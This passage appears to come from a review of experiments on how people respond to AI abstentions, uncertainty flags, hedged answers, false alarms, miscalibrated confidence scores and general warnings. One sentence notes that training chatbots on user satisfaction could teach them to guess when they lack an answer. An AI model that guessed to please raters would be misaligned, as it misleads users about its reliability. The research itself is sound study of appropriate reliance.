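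The chatbot's abstentions made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought its other answers were (p = 0.791). People rated true answers about 0.8 points higher than false ones on a five-point scale, whether or not the chatbot abstained. They also did not think a chatbot that abstained was more confident in its remaining answers.

People were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions by roughly 1.6 points, about twice the margin by which true answers beat false ones. Giving a reason for abstaining helped only when abstentions were rare.

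| Message | Satisfaction when 2 of 18 replies were abstentions | Satisfaction when 4 of 18 were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Doubling the number of abstentions therefore did not change the low score of a bare message, but it removed most of the benefit of an explained one. People's overall opinion of the chatbot was about the same in every group, except that people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the chatbot that never abstained. These people were also worse than others at telling true answers from false ones, so removing abstentions to please them would deprive the people who need abstentions most. Nahar and colleagues add that developers use human ratings to train chatbots, so training on satisfaction could teach a model to guess.

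The null result for accuracy is weaker than it looks. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment would probably not have detected a rise as small as the one for headlines, which took thousands of participants to measure. The replies also came in random order, so people saw some answers before the first abstention, which could not have affected their ratings of those answers. On average, this was true of a third of the other answers when there were two abstentions and a fifth when there were four.

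The chatbot was also wrong on half of the questions it answered. People noticed this to some extent, so they had little reason to conclude that it answered only when it was likely to be right. A real system that abstained well would make fewer errors on the questions it answered, and people might then trust those answers more, which they didn't do here.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two AI experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. Wolczynski and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each piece of AI advice, and abstentions did not raise these ratings, even among the experts, who accepted more advice. Neither experiment therefore found an implied truth effect. Nahar and colleagues did not measure acceptance, so their ratings would not show whether abstentions make people more willing to act on advice for some reason other than belief.

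The mix of users also matters. In the finance experiment, overall acceptance was 64% with either adviser because a rise among experts cancelled out a fall among the rest. Without the split by expertise, this would have looked like another null result. The chatbot experiment did not measure how much participants thought they knew about the topics, and most had no special reason to feel expert in general-knowledge questions.

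The headline experiments suggest that it could also matter whether people know the rule for when an aid warns or abstains. In the 2017 experiment, which did not explain the tags, about a fifth of the participants asked thought that the untagged headlines had been verified. In 2019, after an explanation and with much bolder stamps, nearly two-fifths did. The explanation may not have caused the increase, because the stamps and other things changed too. The instructions in the finance experiment described the adviser as selective, while the chatbot only said that it was unable to answer. The finance announcement had no visible effect before the first abstention, but there were too few decisions at that stage to rule one out. A similar announcement would be risky for a real aid. Participants read that all advice was "high-confidence", and an OOD detector can't guarantee that for the cases it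 lets through.

A "FALSE" stamp and an abstention also suggest different things about the other items. The stamp is evidence of an outside checker who may have examined the neighboring headlines, whereas a chatbot's abstention mainly suggests that it lacks an answer to that question. A flag from a detector that screens every case is more like the stamp, so flags may produce a stronger implied truth effect than abstentions do, though none of these experiments compared the two.

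### Wrong answers that carry no flag

Few studies measure the most important outcome, which is whether flagging some outputs makes people accept more wrong outputs that aren't flagged. Nahar and colleagues come closest, since their participants rated false answers that carried no warning, but a rating doesn't show whether someone would act on the answer. In the finance experiment the AI gave no wrong advice, so accepting more of it could only appear beneficial. Harris and colleagues flagged every error and Jabbour and colleagues hid nearly every bad prediction, which left hardly any unflagged wrong outputs for people to over-rely on.

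One reason for the gap is cost. Suppose that people catch 30% of unflagged errors when no flags exist and 20% when some other outputs have flags. An experiment needs about 290 decisions on wrong, unflagged outputs in each group to detect this drop reliably. At the example's error rate of 5.8%, that takes about 5,000 unflagged cases per group. Researchers can save money by making errors more common, but participants may then notice that the AI is poor and become more careful than real users.

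The choice of measure matters too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct).

In that study, half of the AI's answers were wrong, and false trust varied a lot with the kind of explanation. It was lowest when people saw points for and against the answer. False trust would be a poor measure for unflagged outputs with a realistic error rate, because it would hardly change if people stopped scrutinizing them. In the example, it is 4.2% if people catch 30% of the errors and reject no right answers, and 5.8% if they catch none. The share of wrong outputs that people catch is a much more sensitive measure.

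Over-reliance on unflagged outputs could persist when people get no feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback found an AI that had been wrong on every earlier question as persuasive as one that had always been right. People adjusted only when they learned the correct answers. A radiologist who rarely hears how a case turned out would therefore have trouble noticing that unflagged outputs are less accurate than they seem.

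Some wrong answers contain clues that they are wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A number next to an X-ray contains no such clue. Nobody has tested whether people look less for contradictions when a system also flags some of its answers.

The problem may be worse when flags mark parts of a single answer. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method that scores how uncertain a language model is about each passage, so that an interface can highlight the doubtful ones. Its developers warn that users may assume the rest has been checked. Uncertainty scores based on whether a model repeats itself are lowest when it makes the same false claim every time, so the most consistent errors would not be highlighted. The developers raise this as a concern about the design and did not measure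 it.

Marking the parts of an answer that seem sound carries a similar risk. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers in which highlights linked the reasoning to supporting facts in the question. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25%, but they made the students more likely to believe an answer was right.

*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, discusses letting people read the text before any highlights appear, so that they would judge the unmarked passages for themselves. The developers haven't tested this, and they caution that people who have already formed a view may resist a later correction.

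## Experiments on false flags and alarm fatigue

Much of the evidence on false warnings comes from older research on automated alarms, in which psychologists deliberately make an alarm err and measure how people's responses change. This research is relevant to how quickly the extra checking fades as the number of flags grows, which is the least certain quantity in the threshold rule.

### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

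*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that people trust an alarm system in two separate ways, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed the idea. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is not acting while it is silent. Since "reliance" has a wider meaning in research on AI advice, "response to alarms" and "trust in silence" are clearer names. False alarms make an alarm less informative, while misses make silence less informative, so a rational user would adjust compliance and reliance separately.

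For an AI aid, trust in silence means being ready to accept an unflagged output. If this is separate from trust in flags, the only downside of flagging more cases is that people respond less strongly to flags.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which they published as a journal article the next year. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In half the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure, and these students knew in advance what kind of mistake their aid made. The table gives the students' d′ for telling failures from normal readings and their average response time.

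| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were right | d′ | Response time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its true alarms but took so long that they were probably checking the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of its false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid answered its true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid, so misses did not slow the response to alarms.

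To measure how much people trusted the aid when it was silent, the researchers looked at joystick tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alarm. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely ignore the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and 98 and 131 for the other two groups. False alarms therefore also seemed to weaken trust in the aid's silence, at least as much as misses did.

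Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also suggest that people look at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. The second explanation fits their design well, because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Anyone who expects an alarm nine times out of ten has a good reason to look at the gauge beforehand, even if they fully trust the aid when it is silent.

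An eye-tracking study by the same group, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also found that pilots with an aid prone to false alarms looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. But the study was small, and other experiments had conflicting results. Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) lists several on each side. A later test by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, is among those that found the two kinds of trust were not fully separate.

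### When most alarms are false

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a much wider range in the share of alarms that were false. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected a new container about every ten seconds and showed a red light if it was bad or a green light if it was good. The system caught 80% of bad containers and gave false alarms on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how common bad containers were so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Participants practiced with feedback and then learned the exact figures.

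In the first experiment, where participants could not check a container, by the second block of trials they acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true and almost all alarms when at least 70% were true. Researchers call the tendency to ignore a system that often gives false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*.

The average looks like *probability matching*, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If a share p of alarms is true and a person answers a random share p of them, the expected share of right decisions is

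p² + (1 − p)².

If 30% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 30% of them will be right 58% of the time, whereas a person who ignores every alarm will be right 70% of the time. Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is therefore worse than always choosing the likelier answer, unless misses and false alarms differ greatly in how much harm they do.

Individual behavior varied more than the average suggests. Of the 35 participants for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them. Most of those in the middle group answered more alarms than matching predicts. Manzey and colleagues point out that ignoring the alarms was rational, since both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty and participants could not tell true alarms from false ones. Ignoring them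 also left more time for the arithmetic.

In the other three experiments, participants could take about eight seconds to check the container's real data, which always showed whether the alarm was true. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants checked most alarms and made the right decision on 98% of them. When 70% of alarms were true, participants more often acted without checking and were right on only 82%. The share of alarms that people ignored also fell from the first block to the second, so there was no sign of fatigue over roughly half an hour.

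Checking reduced the number of supply orders participants sent. When at most half the alarms were true, they sent about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 when checking was impossible. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds made little difference. Adding a third task brought the cry-wolf effect back, but mainly when one alarm in ten was true. A quarter of that group ignored more than 90% of alarms. When three alarms in ten were true, checking was still the most common response.

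People were more sensitive to misses. When they could check green lights, they almost never did if 2% were wrong, but they checked about 40% if 7% were wrong. With the third task, they checked only about 9%. In the hypothetical 10,000 cases, 5.8% of unflagged outputs are wrong, so users who knew this might check many of them if they had time.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms weakened people's trust in the aid's green lights. However, the groups with the most false alarms also had the most reliable green lights, because bad containers were rare in those groups. That would have made a small loss of trust hard to detect.

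Schuler's meta-analysis covered 22 studies in which people did at least two tasks at once. For each 10-point drop in the share of alarms that were true, the number of alarms people acted on without checking fell by about 7 in 100, while the number they checked rose by about 5. This implies that they ignored only about 2 more in 100, but that estimate is rough because the checking figure comes from three articles.

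Even so, this decline is much gentler than the one invented for the earlier threshold example. There, moving from the strict setting to the loose one lowered the share of flagged outputs that were wrong from 29% to 14%, and the benefit of each flag fell by about two-fifths. For the same change, Schuler's slopes would predict only about 3 more ignored flags in 100. The middle setting is therefore probably better than the strict one if checks are quick and people aren't overloaded. Under heavy load, the strict setting looks safer, because the loose setting's 14% is close to the level at which Manzey and colleagues' busiest participants gave up on alarms.

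### When an aid does more harm than good

In a meta-analysis, Wickens and Dixon (2007) tried to find the reliability below which an aid is worse than no aid. Reliability here means the share of cases in which the aid is right, whether it flags something or stays silent. They scored 35 comparisons by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid, then fitted a line to the scores against reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

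Later work makes the figure less certain. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. It used effect sizes instead of statistical significance, because significance also depends on the number of participants. The line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies included any aid that made people do worse. Both came from Dixon and Wickens's group and used similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate.

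Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and report that only the last two improved detection. That fits a reliability threshold somewhere between 60% and 85%, but this range is too wide to be much use to a designer.

A bigger problem for flags is that overall reliability means little when errors are rare. The hypothetical detector correctly judges whether an output is wrong in 82% of cases, so it easily passes the 70% test, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right in 91.5%. Rein and colleagues ran into the same problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software comfortably passed the test when they counted the many pairs of aircraft it rightly ignored, and failed when they left those pairs out.

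They also looked for a relationship between an aid's benefit and the share of its alarms that were true, and found no reliable one (r = 0.18, p = 0.34). The studies differed in so many other ways that a relationship could still exist, but designers have no established minimum share of true flags to aim for.

### One level of warning or several

A graded alarm shows how likely the danger is, for example with yellow for possible and red for probable. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) compared a two-state alarm with a graded, four-state one while people tracked a target and monitored a display of four numbers. The experiment had only six students, though each completed thousands of trials. According to Schuler, the graded alarm improved performance only when the tracking was difficult. This makes sense, since people with time to look at the numbers have less need for a graded alarm.

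Later results on graded alarms are mixed but mostly favorable. Manzey and colleagues recommend them where people cannot check the alarm against other data, citing an experiment in which graded alarms clearly improved decisions. In *The more the better?*, people made more correct decisions with four or five alarm levels than with three, and four did about as well as five. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no benefit from graded alerts for student pilots.

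The hypothetical example suggests why the gain can be small. Suppose the designer splits the 1,700 flags into 870 strong ones, of which 29% mark wrong outputs, and 830 weak ones, of which 13% do. Suppose also that users have time to check 365 flagged cases.

| Design and response | Wrong outputs among the 365 checked cases |
| --- | --- |
| One level, users pick flags at random | 78 |
| Two levels, users check each kind as often as it is right (probability matching) | 89 |
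| Two levels, users check only strong flags | 106 |
| Only the strong flags exist | 106 |

Grading flags helps even if people respond by probability matching, but they catch only 11 more wrong outputs. Users who respond ideally do no better with two levels than with a single strict threshold, because they never get to the weak flags. The second level helps when workload varies. On a quiet day, users can also check the weak flags, which mark about 110 errors that a single strict threshold would leave unmarked.

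A fair test of graded flags should compare them with a strict single threshold as well as a loose one. Otherwise, part of the apparent benefit of grading may come from people ignoring the weak flags.

### When an AI's confidence is too low

Many AI aids show a confidence score, their estimated chance of being right, instead of raising a flag. Scores that are too low make every output seem more doubtful than it is, much as too many warnings would. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* with people recruited on Prolific, who judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence score, and then answered again.

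The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups of 42 people, but its average confidence was 60% for the first group, 70% for the second and 80% for the third. After ten practice photos without feedback, the researchers asked participants whether the confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of the first group recognized that it was too low, and only 26% of the third group recognized that it was too high. Random guessing would have given 33%. Most participants thought the scores were about right.

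In a second experiment, 126 new participants read before the practice photos whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback after each practice photo and saw the overall accuracy at the end. With this added help, about three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI described it correctly.

Li and colleagues call over-reliance *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. The table shows both experiments.

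| Average confidence | Help | Adoption of AI advice | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (too low) | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

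The misuse and disuse rates can't simply be the share of wrong advice people adopted and the share of right advice they rejected, because someone who adopted 28% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 73% of the right ones could not have adopted 57% overall. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

Without help, scores that were too low raised disuse by 10 points and nearly halved the gain in accuracy. Scores that were too high reduced the gain by about as much, through misuse. People working alone got about 65% of these photos right, and the AI got 70%. Accurate scores would have brought people to roughly 77%, while miscalibrated scores would have left them at about 72%, losing most of the improvement over the AI alone.

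People who learned that the AI was overconfident followed less of its bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice, and their accuracy gain did not differ significantly from that of people who weren't told. Learning that the AI was underconfident hardly changed how often people rejected its good advice. Participants who learned about either fault also trusted the AI's predictions less, though only its stated confidence was faulty and the predictions were as accurate as before.

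The help may have been too vague to act on. Participants with the underconfident AI read an example of an AI that shows 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Their own AI showed 60% and was right 70% of the time, but nobody told them to add ten points to its score. Telling them that their AI was right 70% of the time when it showed 60% might have worked better, but a developer who knows the size of the error can correct the score instead.

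### How far the alarm results apply to flags

An alarm signals an event in the world, such as a gauge leaving its safe range, whereas an OOD flag signals that an input is unlike the data the aid was trained on. People can usually find out whether an alarm was false. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, for example, students saw the screen flash green or red after every trial. But a radiologist who reads a flagged scan learns only whether they agree with the AI. If both make the same mistake, the flag looks false even though the AI's output was wrong. Flags may therefore seem less useful than they are, especially for errors that people and models share.

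The right response to a flag is also different. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants had to either act on an alarm or ignore it, so they had good reason to ignore a system that was mostly wrong. People need only look more closely at a flagged input, as in the experiments in which participants could check. Those results are encouraging, but participants there got a certain answer in 8 to 14 seconds. A second look at a child's X-ray may not settle the question, and a further test that does may take hours. People who check ten flagged scans and remain unsure about most of them might lose interest faster than the plant operators did.

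Experiments with news headlines suggest that warnings make people trust unmarked items more, whereas Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms made people trust an aid's silence less. Both findings could be right, because a warning that seems accurate suggests that the checker is competent and that the items it didn't flag can be trusted, while repeated false warnings suggest that it is not competent.

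If that happens, the share of false flags also affects how people treat unflagged outputs. Some loss of trust in unflagged outputs could even be useful, since most errors in the hypothetical example carry no flag. In Dixon and colleagues' task, the extra attention to the gauge was wasted because the alarm never missed a problem. With an AI aid, extra checking might catch errors that the detector missed, but it would use up time that the aid was meant to save.

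False flags from an AI aid could also damage trust in the AI's predictions, which a simple alarm system doesn't make. The drop in trust among Li and colleagues' participants suggests that a detector that raises many false flags might lead people to reject a good model's answers, including the unflagged ones. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues varied confidence scores rather than flags.

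Finally, laboratory experiments are short and their alarms are frequent. Dixon and colleagues' session lasted 40 minutes, with a failure in every second trial, while hospital staff may see alerts on every shift for years. These experiments mostly show how people adjust to an alarm's known error rate, not how they gradually become less responsive to alarms.

Schuler describes an experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues in which the reliability of an aid for identifying vessels switched between 55% and 95%. People who began with the less reliable version increased their use of it only gradually after it improved, while those who began with the more reliable version cut back more sharply when it got worse. People may therefore be slow to rely on an aid that launched with too many false flags, even after the designer has fixed the threshold.

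## Experiments on the wording and form of the message

After choosing a threshold, a designer still has to word the message and decide whether to put it inside the answer, on parts of the answer or in a permanent notice. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of chatbots, which can express doubt in an ordinary sentence.

### Hedged answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people on Mechanical Turk eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer from memory. Everyone could search the web. One group worked without AI, and the others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Four of the eight replies were wrong. In two of the AI groups, half the replies opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not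 clear, but it seems"). The researchers chose which replies to hedge at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether a reply was wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 58% (by coincidence) | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment doesn't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear". These two groups differed significantly only in how much people wanted to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

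The researchers also split the correct answers by whether the AI's reply was correct and whether it included a hedge, in an analysis they call exploratory.

| AI's reply | First-person group: no hedge | First-person group: hedge | Impersonal group: no hedge | Impersonal group: hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 92% | 89% | 95% | 83% |
| Wrong | 44% | 52% | 33% | 48% |

Even with a hedge, people accepted about half of the wrong replies. People without AI were wrong on only 35% of the same questions.

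The two wordings may have worked differently. An impersonal hedge had a large effect on the reply that contained it. A first-person hedge had a smaller effect on its own reply, but people who saw first-person hedges also caught 44% of the wrong replies without a hedge, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. If that difference is real, an occasional "I'm not sure" made people more careful with every reply, which is the opposite of an implied truth effect. This evidence is tentative because the figures come from separate statistical models and Kim and colleagues didn't test the comparison.

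The same figures show how doubtful a reply should be before a hedge pays. A first-person hedge gained 8.4 percentage points on wrong replies and lost 3.0 on right ones. If p is the chance that the reply is wrong, the hedge raises accuracy when

8.4·p > 3.0·(1 − p),

which means p above 26%. For the impersonal hedge, which gained 15.2 points and lost 11.7, p must be above 43%. In the hypothetical 10,000 cases, 21.5% of flagged outputs were wrong, so putting either hedge on every flagged output would slightly lower accuracy. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people more suspicious would have helped.

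The wording also affected why people thought the system was uncertain. When asked, 52% of the impersonal group and 41% of the first-person group blamed a hard question or poor or conflicting sources. Limitations of the AI came up in 21% of the first-person group's answers and 7% of the impersonal group's. When an input is unusual, the problem is usually the AI's limitations, so a message that makes the case itself sound difficult would mislead people.

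Small changes in wording can matter much more when people have little other information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers introduced by dozens of different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be noise, but the gap between "not sure" and "completely sure" is far too large to be. Hedges had much weaker effects in Kim and colleagues' study, perhaps because the replies there included an explanation and links to sources.

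Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, citing Kim and colleagues, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify each user's next message as accepting the reply, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it. Users checked and challenged hedged replies more often, with a slight tilt towards checking. The hedges were not randomly assigned, so harder questions could explain both the hedging and the checking. The data could also show only checks made by asking the same chatbot, which is a weak form of scrutiny.

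### Hedges on the right cases and on the wrong ones

Kim and colleagues' hedges were random, whereas a real system would try to hedge where it was wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement matters. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones, but the person can't see what it picked. They showed 210 people recordings of such exchanges with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Participants said whether they would accept each move or step in, for example by asking the AI to explain. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece in only 36% of the moves.

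| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The same, plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus a hedge wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

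The description alone prevented about a quarter of the wrong acceptances, with almost no downside. Participants knew which piece the person had asked for, so they could check the AI's choice once they were told what it was. Adding a hedge to wrong moves prevented about the same number again, but the researchers needed the answer key to know which moves to hedge.

The hedges in the fourth row are closer to what a real product could do. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the right one and added a hedge when it spread the probability over many pieces. On these moves, this measure was no better than guessing at telling right choices from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5). Compared with the description alone, the hedges cut acceptance of right moves by 19 points and of wrong moves by only 7. If the AI had been right on 80% of moves, participants who saw only descriptions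 would have chosen correctly on about 71% of moves, and those who also saw these hedges on about 58%.

A better detector should improve on this result. The detector in the hypothetical example would have an AUROC of about 0.73 for wrong outputs if its scores follow bell curves, roughly midway between GPT-4.1's signal and the answer key. The participants also judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences, so the study measures what people say they would do.

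### Highlighted words, disclaimers and missing answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways to make people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing the advice. Good and bad advice were equally likely.

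One group saw the same disclaimer, beginning "Remember to verify this information", under every piece of advice. Another saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a low probability. A third saw the reasoning but not the final answer. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

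| Version | LSAT: helpful advice followed | LSAT: harmful advice followed | Jars: helpful advice followed | Jars: harmful advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| No final answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

With all three versions, participants followed harmful advice at least slightly less often. On the LSAT, they also seemed to follow helpful advice less often when the message used highlighting or left out the answer, though those drops could be due to chance. On the jars, leaving out the answer more clearly reduced the use of helpful advice, from 91% to 67% when any movement towards the advice counted as use. Participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and some may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

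These trade-offs depend on how often the AI's advice is helpful. The LSAT figures imply that if nine in ten pieces of advice were helpful, people with plain advice would respond correctly in about 64% of disagreements, and people with highlights in 53%.

The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the balance of helpful to harmful reliance, and only on the LSAT. The evidence for disclaimers is weak because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers made 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that alarm fatigue could weaken its effect in longer use.

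Highlighting was the only version that made people rate the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring. On the LSAT, people who saw highlights also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that highlighting can increase agreement with an AI. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a second saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw each word highlighted according to its uncertainty, and a fourth saw no scores.

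Word shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, so they seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking elsewhere. No display reliably improved accuracy.

The result fits the SpanUQ developers' worry that highlights make the rest of an answer look checked, but doesn't prove it. The three displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so the level of detail may not explain the result. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to truth, because a model can give a low probability to a correct word that has a synonym and a high probability to a false drug name.

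### Warnings that apply to every case

A general warning is easy to add because it needs no detector. It may be a notice at the start or a line under every answer, but it is the same whether the output is right or wrong.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested the effect of urging people to be sceptical before a task. In four experiments with 131 people in total, participants first sorted images alone, either by the shape of a figure or by whether a picture was real or AI-generated. In a later session they received advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell to 45% over three blocks of trials, then recovered. One group read beforehand that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

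The call for scepticism did not help. The advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other group. The sceptical group did about as badly as the other when the advice was wrong, and improved slightly less when it was right. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit the researchers had expected.

The two groups read similar text, since both were told that the AI could make errors. The result is therefore stronger evidence against adding a sentence about caution than against telling people that an AI can be wrong.

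Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on that second question. Participants played clinicians who sorted made-up tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was always wrong on one type, which was split 40 to 60 in the first experiment and 60 to 40 in the other two. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they were wrong on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

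| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations ... are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% of the recommendations ... are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning about errors and bias | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
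| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: the same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people told "20% wrong" did better than those told "80% correct", as research on framing would predict, but the difference was not significant. Only the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the AI's advice.

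The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. In the third, people with AI made about eight times as many errors on these samples as people without it, whether or not they had been warned. After the AI was turned off, warned participants still carried over some of its bias, but apparently less than unwarned participants did. Only the unwarned group's error rate differed significantly from that of people who had never had AI. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than the second.

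The third experiment also shows that people can know how often an AI errs without knowing which of its answers to reject. About 85% of the participants who got a general warning said they had noticed errors, and on average they put the AI's error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. Yet they made the AI's mistake on about a third of the samples that it always got wrong, even though people working without the AI got nearly all of these right. A flag on samples with a nearly even split could have shown them which answers to doubt, but nobody tested one in this task.

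General warnings may have more effect on how people rate answers. Nahar and colleagues cite research, including a 2024 study of their own, in which people rated false chatbot answers as less accurate than true ones, particularly when given a warning. Those ratings don't show whether people would have acted differently.

Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning might work better if it stays on screen throughout the task than if it appears only beforehand. The results fit this idea loosely, since Bo and colleagues' disclaimer stayed on screen and Vicente and Matute's warning appeared only beforehand. But the tasks differed too much to settle the question, and people may tune out a disclaimer sooner when it stays on screen because they see it more often.

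### Explaining why there is no answer

Most research on the wording of abstentions measures which messages people like. According to Nahar and colleagues, Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people were more frustrated by brief denials without a reason than by informative ones, and rated the brief denials as less useful and less appropriate. Zheng and colleagues (2025) likewise found that people viewed explained refusals more favorably than direct ones, but still preferred full compliance, which an aid with no reliable output can't offer.

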